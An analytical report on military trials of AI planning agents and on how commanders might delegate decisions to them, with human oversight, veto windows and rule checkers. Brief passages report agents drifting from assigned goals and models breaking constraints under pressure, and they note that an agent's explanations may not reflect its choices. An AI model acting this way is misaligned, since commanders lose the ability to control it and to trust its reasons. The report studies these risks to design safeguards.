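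Thunderforge is a US military planning project in which Scale AI takes part. Two of the company's staff, Tadross and Jonker (2026), say in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that US operational plans take two years to write and are often out of date by the time they are printed. They want agents to test the assumptions behind each course of action by running thousands of physics-based simulations overnight, and to revise the plan as the battlefield changes.

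Tadross and Jonker write about most of this as work to come, saying for example that the agents "will be designed" to run the simulations. They also distinguish capabilities that research has yet to prove from those that are robust, accredited and ready for a mission, but they don't say which kind Thunderforge has. They would go further than the official description of Agent Network and move commanders from in the loop to on the loop, because they regard manual review as a fatal bottleneck.

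The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control is further along, since soldiers of the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions are training with it, including in live-fire exercises. It puts data from many sensors and units into a shared layer that every echelon can access. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division told Osborn (2026) that the division can now move faster than it could before, and that its commanding general bases decisions on the rawest and most recent data.

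Osborn gives the time from sensor to weapon as milliseconds in one passage and seconds in another. Nobody can read and approve a request for fire in milliseconds, so the shorter figure must cover only the time software takes to process and pass on data. Rangel's account is encouraging, but it is the impression of an officer who helps to develop the system, and he gives no measurements comparing it with the equipment it replaces. Sharing data across echelons might help with the problem of the idle battalion that its brigade commander is holding back, but only if the brigade enters its reason as well as the battalion's position.

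### Programmes outside the United States

Much less evidence is available for other countries. In September 2026, Braga and colleagues proposed an architecture for Brazil's navy, army and air force, but it has no prototype. They suggest building one from existing software and from open models running on Brazilian servers, then trying it in a simulated joint exercise.

Tadross and Jonker, writing for Scale AI, say that China is reorganising its forces around "command brains" meant to overwhelm opponents who lack AI. In a separate paper on wargaming, Scale AI says that the People's Liberation Army increasingly uses AI in experiments and wargames to improve its plans and doctrine. These claims are plausible, but Scale AI sells the proposed American response, and neither account includes evidence of how well the Chinese systems perform.

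US European Command developed, with Stanley's office, a digital environment that NATO and the European Union use mainly to coordinate training and security assistance for Ukraine. Stanley describes it as a place to collaborate and mentions no agents in it. Allied officers have had more direct experience of AI tools in the US Air Force's trials. Canadians took part from the start, and British officers joined in September 2025.

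### The Air Force's sprints

The Air Force calls these trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. During each two-week event in Las Vegas, programmers from several companies and one military team build software alongside the people who would use it. The users are mostly air battle managers, officers who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. They work through a simulated battle, and assessors compare their performance with and without the software.

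Each of the first three sprints dealt with one part of the battle manager's job. DASH 1 covered deciding what to do about an object or unit once it has been noticed, for example whether to attack, rescue or resupply it. DASH 2 covered choosing the best available weapon for a target. DASH 3 covered whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling, reconnaissance and cyber support it would need. The follow-up in May 2026, MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), linked all three parts.

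The published figures come mainly from the Air Force itself. They appear in three articles by Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for an Air Force command and control wing: *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), and *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. They also appear in the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The War Zone obtained more figures for DASH 2 from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the series.

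| Trial | Software teams | Time | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | 5 | One seventh of the time that crews took without the software | Three times as many valid ones | Errors on par with humans |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | 7 | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for humans | 30 times as many (Department of War), or 10 against 3 (Claude) | Accuracy on par with humans |
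| DASH 3, September 2025 | 7 | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for humans | No figure | Best software 97% viable, humans 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | 7 | Five or six tasks in the time that one took before | No figure | No figure |

The gain in speed is large in every trial, and would still be large even if many of the details were doubtful. But the figures don't all measure the same thing. For DASH 1, Henley reports how long the human and the software together took to reach a decision. Crews first worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then faced a similar one with the new software. The times for DASH 2 and DASH 3 cover only how long the software took to produce its options, not how long a person would need to read them.

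By General Claude's figures, the software produced ten options in eight seconds, while the officers produced three in sixteen minutes. The time saved depends much more on how long officers take to check the options than on whether the software takes eight seconds or eighty. Suppose an officer has to check all ten. At one minute each, the team would need just over ten minutes and still save almost six. At two minutes each, it would need just over twenty and would have been quicker without the software. The break-even point is about 95 seconds an option. The one- and two-minute checking times are invented, and an officer might need to check only two or three options if the tool ranked them well.

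More options can make this worse. Two of the companies in DASH 2 each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, thinks this output lets commanders pursue several attacks at once. But no officer could read 300 options for one target, so the software would have to discard nearly all of them before anyone looked. This output is also hard to reconcile with General Claude's ten options to three. He may have been describing what the crews saw while the department counted everything the software produced, but neither account explains the difference.

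General Claude described the quality of the options more cautiously than the official release did. He told The War Zone that they "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of pairing a target with a weapon that has an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. An experienced officer would probably catch that mistake, but only if she knew the weather and thought to consider it. He partly blamed the short development time, and expected a human to check viability for the foreseeable future. The Department of War reports that changing one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. This suggests that programmers can improve such software quickly, but 30% of the tool's recommendations in the trial were invalid.

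The most striking result comes from DASH 3, where 97% of the best software's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' options. If this result holds up, it strongly supports letting software draft courses of action, but there are several reasons for caution.

- The 97% belongs to the best of the machines, and Henley sets it beside typical human performance. The best human crew might have done much better than 48%, and the other software may have done worse than 97%.
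- Henley doesn't identify who judged the options, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. She also gives no number of options behind either percentage.
- The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. This makes it hard to tell whether the developers had fixed the kind of mistake that General Claude described.
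- A viable plan is one that could work. It may still be a poor plan, or one that serves the wrong purpose.

One of the operators, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a good starting point. She was sceptical at first but trusted the software more as she used it. Ohlund says that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs, but an option with nothing invented in it can still fail to account for cloud cover.

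### Linking the pieces together

MASH was a harder test. In each simulation, three programs from different companies worked in sequence. One proposed what to do about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third built the supporting plan. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote the software that connects them, which the Air Force calls an orchestrator. Henley describes it as a way for different companies' tools to exchange data. It isn't clear that it also decides how to divide up a problem, as the orchestrator in an agent system does.

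Errors can build up in a chain like this. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time, all three will be right in about 73% of cases. If each is right 97% of the time, the figure is about 91%. These figures assume that the errors are independent and that nobody catches them along the way. A person who reviews only the final plan may find it hard to notice that the first program misjudged the target. The viability of the whole chain is therefore the most interesting number MASH could produce, but the service's release doesn't include it. Ohlund says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results.

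The one figure in the release comes from a participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who says that a task took his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. Some of the improvement may be due to a week's practice. The airmen and Space Force personnel also served as expert evaluators while giving constant feedback to developers who sat directly behind them. This is probably a very good way to build software, but it is a weaker test of how well the software will work for officers who did not help develop it.

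Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, but is expected to prepare such options for a general who does. MASH's software does part of this preparation. It can therefore put together, perhaps in a minute, a plan that needs consent from several commanders. The trial's published results don't include how long getting that consent would take.

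ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later Air Force sprint in the series, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew and researchers collected data on the operators' workload. The organisers want to move successful tools from the sprint to classified networks for operational use.

### Language models at the Army War College

The Army has had less success with language models. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, base much of their doubt about agentic staffs on wargames at the US Army War College. In an experiment with officers from the Army's theatre headquarters for North America, the models couldn't calculate reliably, couldn't really reason about geography, and had no dependable memory of anything beyond the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

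All three matter to a theatre headquarters, whose staff must calculate how much fuel a division burns, judge whether a port is close enough to supply it, and remember what the commander ruled out two weeks ago. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that an agentic staff would have the same models carry out series of such tasks without supervision, so a mistake in one would affect the next.

A later game, on 18 July 2025, used a Pacific scenario and was part of a course for theatre army staff. One team had Scale AI's Donovan platform, running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of what they had seen in earlier trials, the organisers discouraged the team from using it at first. The players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. It produced a plan that looked valid but ignored the limits on their resources. The players took thirty minutes to notice this, and even then one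 deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

The account is vivid but covers only one team. Human planners also forget resource limits, and Wilcox and Metcalf don't compare the team's play with how the same officers play unaided. They call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", which seems right.

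How much the weaknesses matter today depends partly on the software around the model. An agent can use a calculator for arithmetic, mapping software for distances and a database for a commander's rulings. The tools in DASH 3 took fuel, timing and routes into account in under a minute, which suggests that well-designed software can deal with the first two problems. However, Henley doesn't identify which of the tools relied on language models. An agent with a calculator may also not use it, or may enter the wrong numbers. Even so, the War College's results are a better argument against giving a planning problem to a language model without such tools than against agents in general.

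These results are also getting old. GPT-4o, the only model that Wilcox and Metcalf name, came out in May 2024. They accept that the technology has advanced since the experiments, but they don't report repeating the tests with a later model. The Army War College is extending its use of generative AI in theatre-level games, and its *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* describes the college's search for ways to pay for more experiments. Until somebody repeats the tests, a commander shouldn't assume either that current models share these weaknesses or that they no longer have them. It would be fairly cheap to give the same staff problems to a newer model, with and without tools, and to officers who have only maps and a spreadsheet.

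### Simulated crises

On 1 July 2025, students on the Army's basic course for strategists took part in a national security crisis exercise. They had to recommend US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, with Donovan to help them. The policy they eventually proposed was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation.

The exercise illustrates the value of having time between a recommendation and a decision. The students had time to move away from the first answer. An agent with authority to respond to cyber-attacks might have acted on it. One recommendation from one model is too little to prove that language models escalate, and Wilcox and Metcalf don't say which of the two policies was better.

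Wilcox and Metcalf are more interested in the fact that neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan, which the facilitator thought plainly relevant to a crisis with China. They conclude that such models can't reason abductively, by which they mean drawing an inference about a situation that has no precedent, and that no prompting will overcome this. The conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The connection between China and Taiwan has plenty of precedent, and it must come up constantly in any large collection of text about Chinese policy. A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so the model kept to the subject it was given. If so, asking it "What have we left out?" might have been enough to bring up Taiwan, and an experimenter could test this.

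The students and their software both missed Taiwan, so under either explanation, consulting the software did not protect the students from their own oversight. Only a person with a different background noticed the omission. An agent deciding on its own might have the same gap, with no facilitator to notice it.

Teachers at the Army's Command and General Staff College have used language models in other roles. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes an exercise in large-scale combat in which a model played the headquarters above the students' own, so the software acted as the superior rather than, as usual, the subordinate. This could be useful for training, since a school rarely has enough experienced officers to play every headquarters, but no real forces depend on the result. Small Wars Journal (2026) also reports that in a November 2025 wargame at the college,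 AI helped novice planners produce more and apply doctrine in greater depth.

This is slightly at odds with the War College's experience. Both could be right, because a competent draft may well help a novice do better than he would alone, while a more experienced team may settle for a draft worse than it could have produced itself. Which effect is larger in a real headquarters presumably depends on the staff, the software and the time available.

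### What the trials measured

In the sprints and the War College games, people made the final choice. The organisers measured how fast options appeared, how many there were and sometimes how good they were. These measures suit a tool that advises a staff, and the results on speed are strong. But the trials don't show what would happen if a commander let an agent make a class of decisions for twelve hours while she slept.

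Some of the missing evidence is about how people used the advice. Braga and colleagues would judge a prototype on speed, accuracy and four other measures: how often humans override a recommendation, how long approval takes, what share of recommendations come with a complete trail of evidence, and how often an attacker succeeds in planting false instructions. The published results of the sprints include none of these four. An override rate would have been especially useful. If it showed that the crews in DASH 3 rejected a third of the software's plans, a commander would have a good reason to keep requiring human approval for each one. A rate close to zero would be harder to interpret, since the plans might have been excellent or the crews might have stopped checking them.

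Even Scale AI, which would gain from rapid adoption, concedes in its wargaming paper that current pilots yield "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or procurement. The company blames slow-moving institutions and wants more experiments and broader adoption at the same time, but it would be better to run some of the experiments before broadening adoption.

The Air Force already has most of what it would need for a simple trial of handing over decisions. Its simulated battles put no one at risk, and its crews know the scenarios. In half the runs, the software's preferred option could go ahead without review, within limits the crew had set beforehand. In the other half, the crew would decide as usual, with advice from the same software. Comparing losses, missions completed and breaches of the limits would give a first estimate of how much handing over the decision helps or hurts.

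## How is authority over a decision passed to an agent?

A commander who lets an agent act without review has to specify what it may decide, within what limits, and when it must return the decision to her. The usual labels, such as "human on the loop", are too coarse for this, because two systems with the same label can leave people very different shares of the decision.

### Levels of automation

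*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can set each function at its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For decisions and actions, the model uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan developed earlier with William Verplank. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 3 the computer narrows the choice to a few options, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts without waiting but must then inform the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

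The term "human on the loop" covers agents with very different roles. Suppose two headquarters each have an agent that reassigns units, and in both the duty officer has ten minutes to stop an order, which puts both at level 6. At the northern headquarters, officers choose the sources, interpret the reports and set the priorities, so the agent only matches units to tasks. At the southern one, the agent also chooses the sources, judges which reports to believe and infers what the enemy will do next. The northern officer may see at once that an order depends on a report she has already discounted, while the southern officer has to judge the order using the agent's own picture of the situation. "Human in the loop" is just as broad, since the human makes the final choice at every level from 2 to 5.

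Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, similarly argue that a military system can have some autonomous functions without being autonomous as a whole. They want the system's owners to state which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice. They would give more latitude to software that combines intelligence reports, but require immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets.

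Parasuraman and colleagues judge a proposed level of automation first by its effect on human performance, then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Richard and colleagues observe that Parasuraman's four functions leave out learning, which other accounts of cognition treat separately. An agent with persistent memory keeps changing, so a hand-off needs to specify when the authority expires as well as the level of automation.

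### Designing the hand-off

The commander starts by listing the types of decision. It makes more sense to sort them by their consequences than by what the software does, such as reassigning a unit or requesting a report. A tester who sorted the readiness agent's actions by what the software does would put moving a maintenance unit in the same class as removing the unit that screens the main attack, and might then test only one of them. No one can list every possible action. With 40 units and 15 tasks, there are 560 ways to move one unit to a different task and more than 150,000 ways to move two. But a commander can define a dozen types and rule that anything outside them goes to a human.

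She then sets limits on place, time, force and resources. Richard and colleagues borrow this idea from automated driving, where manufacturers declare the weather, road types and speeds for which a car may drive itself. The readiness agent might be limited to maintenance units south of the river, for twelve hours, using no more than a tenth of the fuel reserve. The limits should cover total moves as well as single ones, because an agent that may move any one maintenance unit could otherwise empty a support area through a series of individually sensible moves. Units that join the force later should stay outside the agent's authority until the commander adds them. The comparison with driving is imperfect because an enemy will try to push an agent into conditions that nobody declared.

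The simplest way to enforce a limit is to withhold the tool an agent would need to break it. An agent without a tool for ordering attacks, for example, can't order one. Nichols restricts his agents' tools and also keeps kill switches. Restricting tools is dependable but crude, because a tool that lets an agent move a maintenance unit would also let it move the screening force.

For each type of decision, the commander chooses between approval, a veto within a set time, and free action followed by a report. With a veto, silence counts as consent. The duty officer may be silent because she agrees, because she is dealing with something else, or because the message never reached her, and the agent can't tell which. A veto therefore suits decisions where waiting does real harm and someone can still recall the order. Approval is better where a mistake would be hard to undo, and free action where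 the decisions are small, frequent and reversible. (How long an officer needs to understand an order before she can veto it is a separate problem.)

Some conditions should force the agent to hand a decision back. Ordinary software can detect many of them, such as an order that would exceed a limit, a unit whose last position report is more than an hour old, a disagreement between two sources, or officers reversing three of the agent's orders in a row. Others depend on the agent's own judgement, for instance that it no longer understands what the commander wants. The agent should return the decision then, but it may not notice that it is confused, so the commander also needs the triggers that software can detect. Annett and Giordano would require every anomaly to produce a signal that a person can recognise in time to act. That is the right aim, though some decisions take effect too quickly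 for a person to respond.

The hardest choice may be what the agent should do when communications fail. Nichols expects it to keep acting within the commander's intent. Annett and Giordano want people always to be able to intervene immediately, which is impossible once the link is down. Nobody can veto an order they haven't seen, so the commander must also decide whether orders subject to a veto go ahead or wait. An enemy could jam the link to make the agent act more freely or stop, depending on which the commander has chosen. The best compromise seems to be a separate, narrower authority for periods without contact. The agent also needs instructions for when the link returns, because it and headquarters may have given the same unit different tasks in the meantime.

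Finally, the record should show who granted the authority and when it lapses. A commander can't delegate authority that she doesn't have, and an orchestrator shouldn't be able to give a subagent more than it received. Authority can lapse at a fixed time or after an event, such as a new phase of the operation, a change of commander or a software update. Richard and colleagues describe another such event, in which one nation's system joins a coalition's network of agents and brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation. Technicians may see only a new connection, but it can change who is able to direct whose forces, so any earlier hand-off would need to be reviewed.

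### Rules that check each action first

Written limits only work if something enforces them. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks an action when the model's output becomes a tool call. If the readiness agent requests a unit move at 0500, for example, the checker looks up the unit's current task, its destination and the time, compares them with the rules, then allows the order, sends it to an officer or blocks it. The checker should be separate from the agent and ignore the agent's reasons, so that a persuasive explanation can't change the result.

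One method mathematically proves certain properties of the rules before deployment, so each proposed action needs only a quick check against the approved policy. Another borrows the idea of a contract from software engineering. Because an agent whose behaviour varies can't be guaranteed to comply every time, the contract sets a minimum probability of compliance. This is more realistic, but breaches can still be likely over many actions. If an agent kept to a rule in 99% of its actions, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one breach in 200 actions would be about 87%. For something like the screen, a commander would want the system to block any action that breaks the rule.

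Rules have to be specific enough for software to check. Software can't directly check a goal such as "Do not weaken the main attack", but it can check a rule such as "No unit with a screening task moves before the attack begins unless the commander approves", provided someone has entered the screening task in the database. If the commander assigned the task by radio and nobody updated the database, the software would treat the unit as an ordinary one and allow it to move. Proving that such rules work in service requires separate testing.

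### Five decisions about moving units

The table applies these choices to an invented division that is about to attack. In every row, the agent asks to give a unit a new task.

| Decision | Setting | Reason | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a maintenance unit between support areas in the rear, with no combat unit losing its support | Act, then report | A mistake does little harm, and the unit can return within hours | Continue until the authority lapses |
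| Send a transport company to a support area within range of enemy artillery | Act unless the duty officer vetoes it within ten minutes | Forward units need supplies soon, and the company can turn back on the way | Order no more of these moves, since nobody can veto them |
| Move a bridging unit from one brigade to another | Approval by the division's operations officer, who first asks both brigades | A brigade may be keeping the unit for a reason that isn't in the data | Leave it where it is |
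| Commit the reserve | Approval by the commander | She can commit it only once, and the choice shapes the rest of the battle | Leave it where it is |
| Remove the unit screening the main attack in the hour before it begins | The commander gives the order herself, and the checker blocks any such order from the agent | The attacking force would be exposed when it is most vulnerable | Leave it in place and keep trying to report any problem |

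Another commander might reasonably choose differently, especially in a retreat, but the table shows why authority should depend on a unit's task and the time rather than on its name. For example, two hours after the attack has passed through, moving the former screening unit might need only the operations officer's approval.

The condition in the top row matters because an agent with no authority over the screen could still send away the fuel trucks that keep the screen moving, which would have much the same effect. Checking the type of unit would miss this, but checking who depends on the trucks would catch it.

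Strict settings also have a drawback. If enemy fire is destroying the screening unit, soldiers may die while the agent waits for the commander. But the block applies only to the agent, so the unit's leader can still pull back and report afterwards, as unit leaders always have.

### Building intent into the software

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, from May 2026, Annett and Giordano call their scheme for building a commander's intent into software SYNTHComm. Its weighting, W(*f*), works on the agent's behaviour, A(*f*), as an equaliser works on a sound, with lasting intent as the bass and quick reactions as the treble. For an ordinary filter, the result would be

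S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*).

A weight of 1 leaves a component unchanged, and a weight near 0 almost removes it.

Engineers have trouble assigning frequencies to decisions. Moving the maintenance unit and removing the screen can each take seconds to decide and an hour to carry out, but only removing the screen affects the main attack. An engineer could put that decision in the low-frequency band because it belongs to the commander's intent, but then a person has already made the important distinction and the frequency adds nothing.

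A filter that favours slow components also delays sudden changes of intent, because it smooths them. If the commander calls off the attack and orders a withdrawal, the agent might go on supporting the attack for some time.

It is also unclear what reducing a decision by 70% would mean, since a unit either moves or stays. Annett and Giordano's group is working on fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, to represent control that humans and machines share to varying extents. This logic might represent how strongly a decision belongs to the commander, but someone would still have to set the threshold at which the agent may issue the order.

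One workable version would use the weights to score options. In an invented example, each option gets a score from 0 to 1 for serving the commander's intent and another for its immediate local benefit. Moving the maintenance unit scores 0.6 and 0.5, while removing the screen to help a hard-pressed neighbour scores 0.1 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on intent and 0.2 on local benefit, the maintenance move wins by 0.58 to 0.26. However, according to the caption of the article's figure, influence shifts from supervisory control to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. If the weights changed to 0.3 and 0.7 as the fighting intensified, removing the screen would win by 0.66 to 0.53. The danger of using weights instead of a prohibition is that an agent could give up the screen just when the attack most needed it.

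So it matters who sets the weights. Breaking Defense's article extends command authority to configuring the system, but doesn't specify who sets the weights. Annett and Giordano's 2025 essay comes closer by dividing the work among three groups: system architects write the basic logic, operational commanders set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors stay in contact and can override the system. A commander would presumably choose the weights within a form that the architects had designed. But she needs to know what changing a weight from 0.8 to 0.7 would do, and she would probably learn that only by watching the agent in many exercises. If the weights also adjust to context, an agent that misjudged the situation could loosen its own limits.

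The article also defines S(*f*) in two ways. In the text, S(*f*) is the system's realised behaviour, the result of applying W to A. In the caption, it stands for supervisory constraints, and frequency refers to changes in operating conditions rather than in the agent's behaviour. The article doesn't explain the difference, but the text and the figure probably describe two versions of the model. In the text, W is a filter acting on the agent, while in the caption it adjusts the balance between supervision and autonomy. An engineer couldn't build both from the same equation, because S is the output of the filter but one of the inputs to the balance.

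Annett and Giordano give more usable advice in the National Defense University's *Losing the Loop*, published a month earlier. It sets out five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | Human role | Main risk | Human engagement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decides directly | Too much confidence in the outputs | Interpret and validate them |
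| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Decides, relying partly on the system | The choice narrows before anyone deliberates | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts as it goes | Oversees and intervenes | Monitoring becomes passive | Set points for intervention and enforce reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Designs and authorises in advance | Responsibility becomes diffuse | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
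| 5. High | Directs itself in complex environments | Has no oversight at the moment of action | Escalation and unclear command | Institutional control, prior validation and limits in doctrine |

The last column is the most useful because it defines each level partly by the work people do. Annett and Giordano also want mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds and decision logs that others can audit. Both would fit easily into a hand-off design.

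But a single scale again gives one label to a whole system, which fits poorly with their point that autonomy belongs to functions. The readiness agent would be at level 4 for maintenance units and level 2 for the reserve. They also say that high-risk situations need deeper human involvement and that time-sensitive operations can use more autonomy, with safeguards. A request to remove the screen in the last hour before an attack is both risky and urgent, and the levels don't determine whether risk or urgency should take priority.

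### How Army Cyber Command decides

US Army Cyber Command has a procedure for real agents, though so far it has used this procedure to keep people involved. In April 2026, the command set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for cyber jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, outlined the steps in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). An agent gets a work role and a job qualification record, as a soldier would. It trains, then goes on a mission while a human watches, and retrains if it makes a mistake. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, the agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and people then gradually let them into the Army's network.

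Eubank and his staff meet every day to set the agents' guardrails. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026), they ask whether a human or an agent should be responsible for each risk, and in August the answer was always a human. Ceder, writing for Military Times, describes a governance board within the command that decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. This is sensible because permission attaches to a task, so an agent can be allowed to sort alerts without also being allowed to shut down a server.

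On 12 October 2026, Eubank told the Association of the United States Army's conference that a human was still in the loop for all the agents' work. It is less clear what that means in practice. He also said that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily, which is different from a human approving each action beforehand, and in August he had described people as both "in and on the loop". Ceder reports his claim that an agent can do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, one daily check would cover about three months of a person's work.

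The public accounts also leave out the standard an agent must meet, how many mistakes the board will tolerate and when a permission lapses. The lapse date matters because an agent retrained since it qualified may need to qualify again. Eubank says none of the agents has strayed, and credits a tight framework in which they are "only allowed to do so much". That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of how the agents will behave when the command relaxes those limits, which it intends to do step by step.

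Project Griffin, an Army effort to build agents that respond to attacks on its networks, may test that. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said at the same conference that the Army planned to give awards to two companies on 16 October. In MeriTalk (2026), he describes the aim as agents that respond autonomously within limits set by a human operator, or respond together with that operator. The Army hasn't yet settled which responses agents may take. Eubank thinks the question is whether people are ready to let the agent act.

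Pugh has also raised the idea of a "risk continuum", Breaking Defense reported after a wargame with technology executives. The Army might accept less human involvement in wartime than in peacetime, because a slow response to a wave of attacks would do more harm. This again weighs the harm from delay against the harm from error. If a surge in attacks automatically triggered the wartime setting, an adversary could start a surge to give the agents more freedom and then exploit their mistakes. A named officer should probably make the switch instead, and the wartime setting should lapse unless the officer renews it.

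### Initiative or misread intent

All of these arrangements work best when a breach is visible. The hardest case is an agent that stays within its limits but changes its priorities, because a good adaptation and a misunderstanding can produce the same order. Richard and colleagues point out that the problem spreads down the echelons. When an agent reorders priorities at a senior headquarters, those below reassign their units to match. Orders based on a misreading of the commander's intent look like any others by the time they reach a company.

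For example, suppose a commander intends to keep a river crossing open until her brigade is over, and an agent orders an air defence battery to move from the bridge to a ford upstream. The agent could have given the same order for either of two reasons. It may have learned that the bridge is damaged and that the brigade will have to use the ford. Or it may have interpreted "crossing" as any usable crossing and chosen the one that was easiest to defend, even though the brigade was still driving towards the bridge.

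Asking the agent for its reason helps if an officer can check that reason against a source, such as the report of damage to the bridge. But a model can give a plausible explanation that had little to do with its choice. A stronger check would be to rerun the decision from the same starting point, with and without the damage report. The staff would need to do this many times, because the agent's answers vary, and they would have to save the state of its memory beforehand. If the agent moves the battery in 18 of 20 runs with the report and in 17 of 20 without it, the report evidently made little difference and something else is driving the decision. Few headquarters could run this check during a battle, but they could do it in an exercise or after a surprising order.

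Even this only shows whether a fact influenced the agent. It may read the report correctly and still misunderstand what the commander wanted, for instance if she meant to hold the bridge as a deception while the brigade crossed elsewhere. Armies reduce such mistakes among human subordinates by having them explain to the commander, before they start, how they plan to carry out her intent. Similarly, an agent could state what it would do in a dozen invented situations, including one with a damaged bridge. The commander could then correct its misunderstandings before handing over the decision, but only those that the dozen situations exposed.

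Opinions differ on how well agents interpret intent. Annett and Giordano wrote in September 2025 that AI systems couldn't yet do it accurately. Nichols believes his agents can, because he learned how to give them intent through trial and error, but he offers no measurements. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents gradually drifted from their assigned goals under pressure or over long tasks. In another set of tests, many leading models broke their constraints when the pressure to achieve a result increased, and newer generations weren't reliably safer. Researchers have proposed several measures of this drift, but commanders don't yet have a standard test of whether an agent is still pursuing their purpose.

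For now, it seems safer to let an agent choose the means and have people set the priorities. The readiness agent could choose which maintenance unit goes where and by which road, but would need approval to decide that the ford matters more than the bridge. This rule does little harm while the agent can reach the commander. It does the most harm when the link is down and the bridge really is damaged, because the battery stays at a bridge that nobody can use.

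## Can a human take the decision back in time?

Vetoes, reports and hand-back triggers all depend on an officer who can step in when an agent gets something wrong, before the effect becomes irreversible. How long she has depends on the decision. She can turn a convoy round until it reaches a road too narrow to turn on, but she can't call back a shell once it has been fired. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that people who have only been watching a machine are often slow to take over from it, though most of these experiments took place in settings very different from a headquarters.

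### The four steps of a hand-back

To take a decision back from an agent, an officer has to notice that something is wrong, rebuild her understanding of the situation, choose what to do instead and act. Suppose the agent sends a fuel convoy north at 0200, towards a gorge that enemy artillery can reach. The trucks will enter the gorge at 0230 and can't turn round once inside. The table compares two officers, using invented times in minutes.

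| Step | Officer who has been routing convoys alongside the agent | Officer who has only been monitoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 4 | 10 |
| Rebuild an understanding of the situation | 2 | 12 |
| Choose another route | 4 | 6 |
| Get the order to the convoy | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 35 |

The first officer's order arrives at 0215. The second officer's order arrives at 0235, five minutes after the convoy has entered the gorge.

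There are reasons to expect a delay at every step. A monitoring officer who has seen hundreds of sensible orders looks less closely at the next one. According to Richard and colleagues, operators monitor a system less attentively as it becomes more reliable in routine work, and are less prepared to intervene when something unusual happens.

When the officer does notice, she has to work out both where the convoy is and what the agent has told other units to do on the assumption that the fuel will arrive. Endsley, a human-factors researcher, distinguishes awareness of the state of the system being controlled from awareness of what the automation is doing. Endsley's slides give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they misunderstood what the aircraft's automation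 was doing.

Choosing takes longer because the agent normally draws up the options. If she asks it for another route, its answer may be based on the same mistaken view of the enemy's artillery. Acting can also take longer, because she may not have spoken to the convoy's leader all night and has to stop the agent from repeating its original order.

### What happens to people who only monitor

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, an older kind of decision software, which then failed. People took longer to decide after the failure, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness (perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next). The amount of control they had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively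 working with information to passively receiving it.

Richard and colleagues also cite a 2014 meta-analysis that combined 18 experiments in fields such as aviation and process control. For each experiment, it calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and several outcomes. A value of +1 means that an outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase. On average, performance in routine conditions rose with automation (+0.51), while situation awareness fell (−0.29), as did performance after the automation failed (−0.34).

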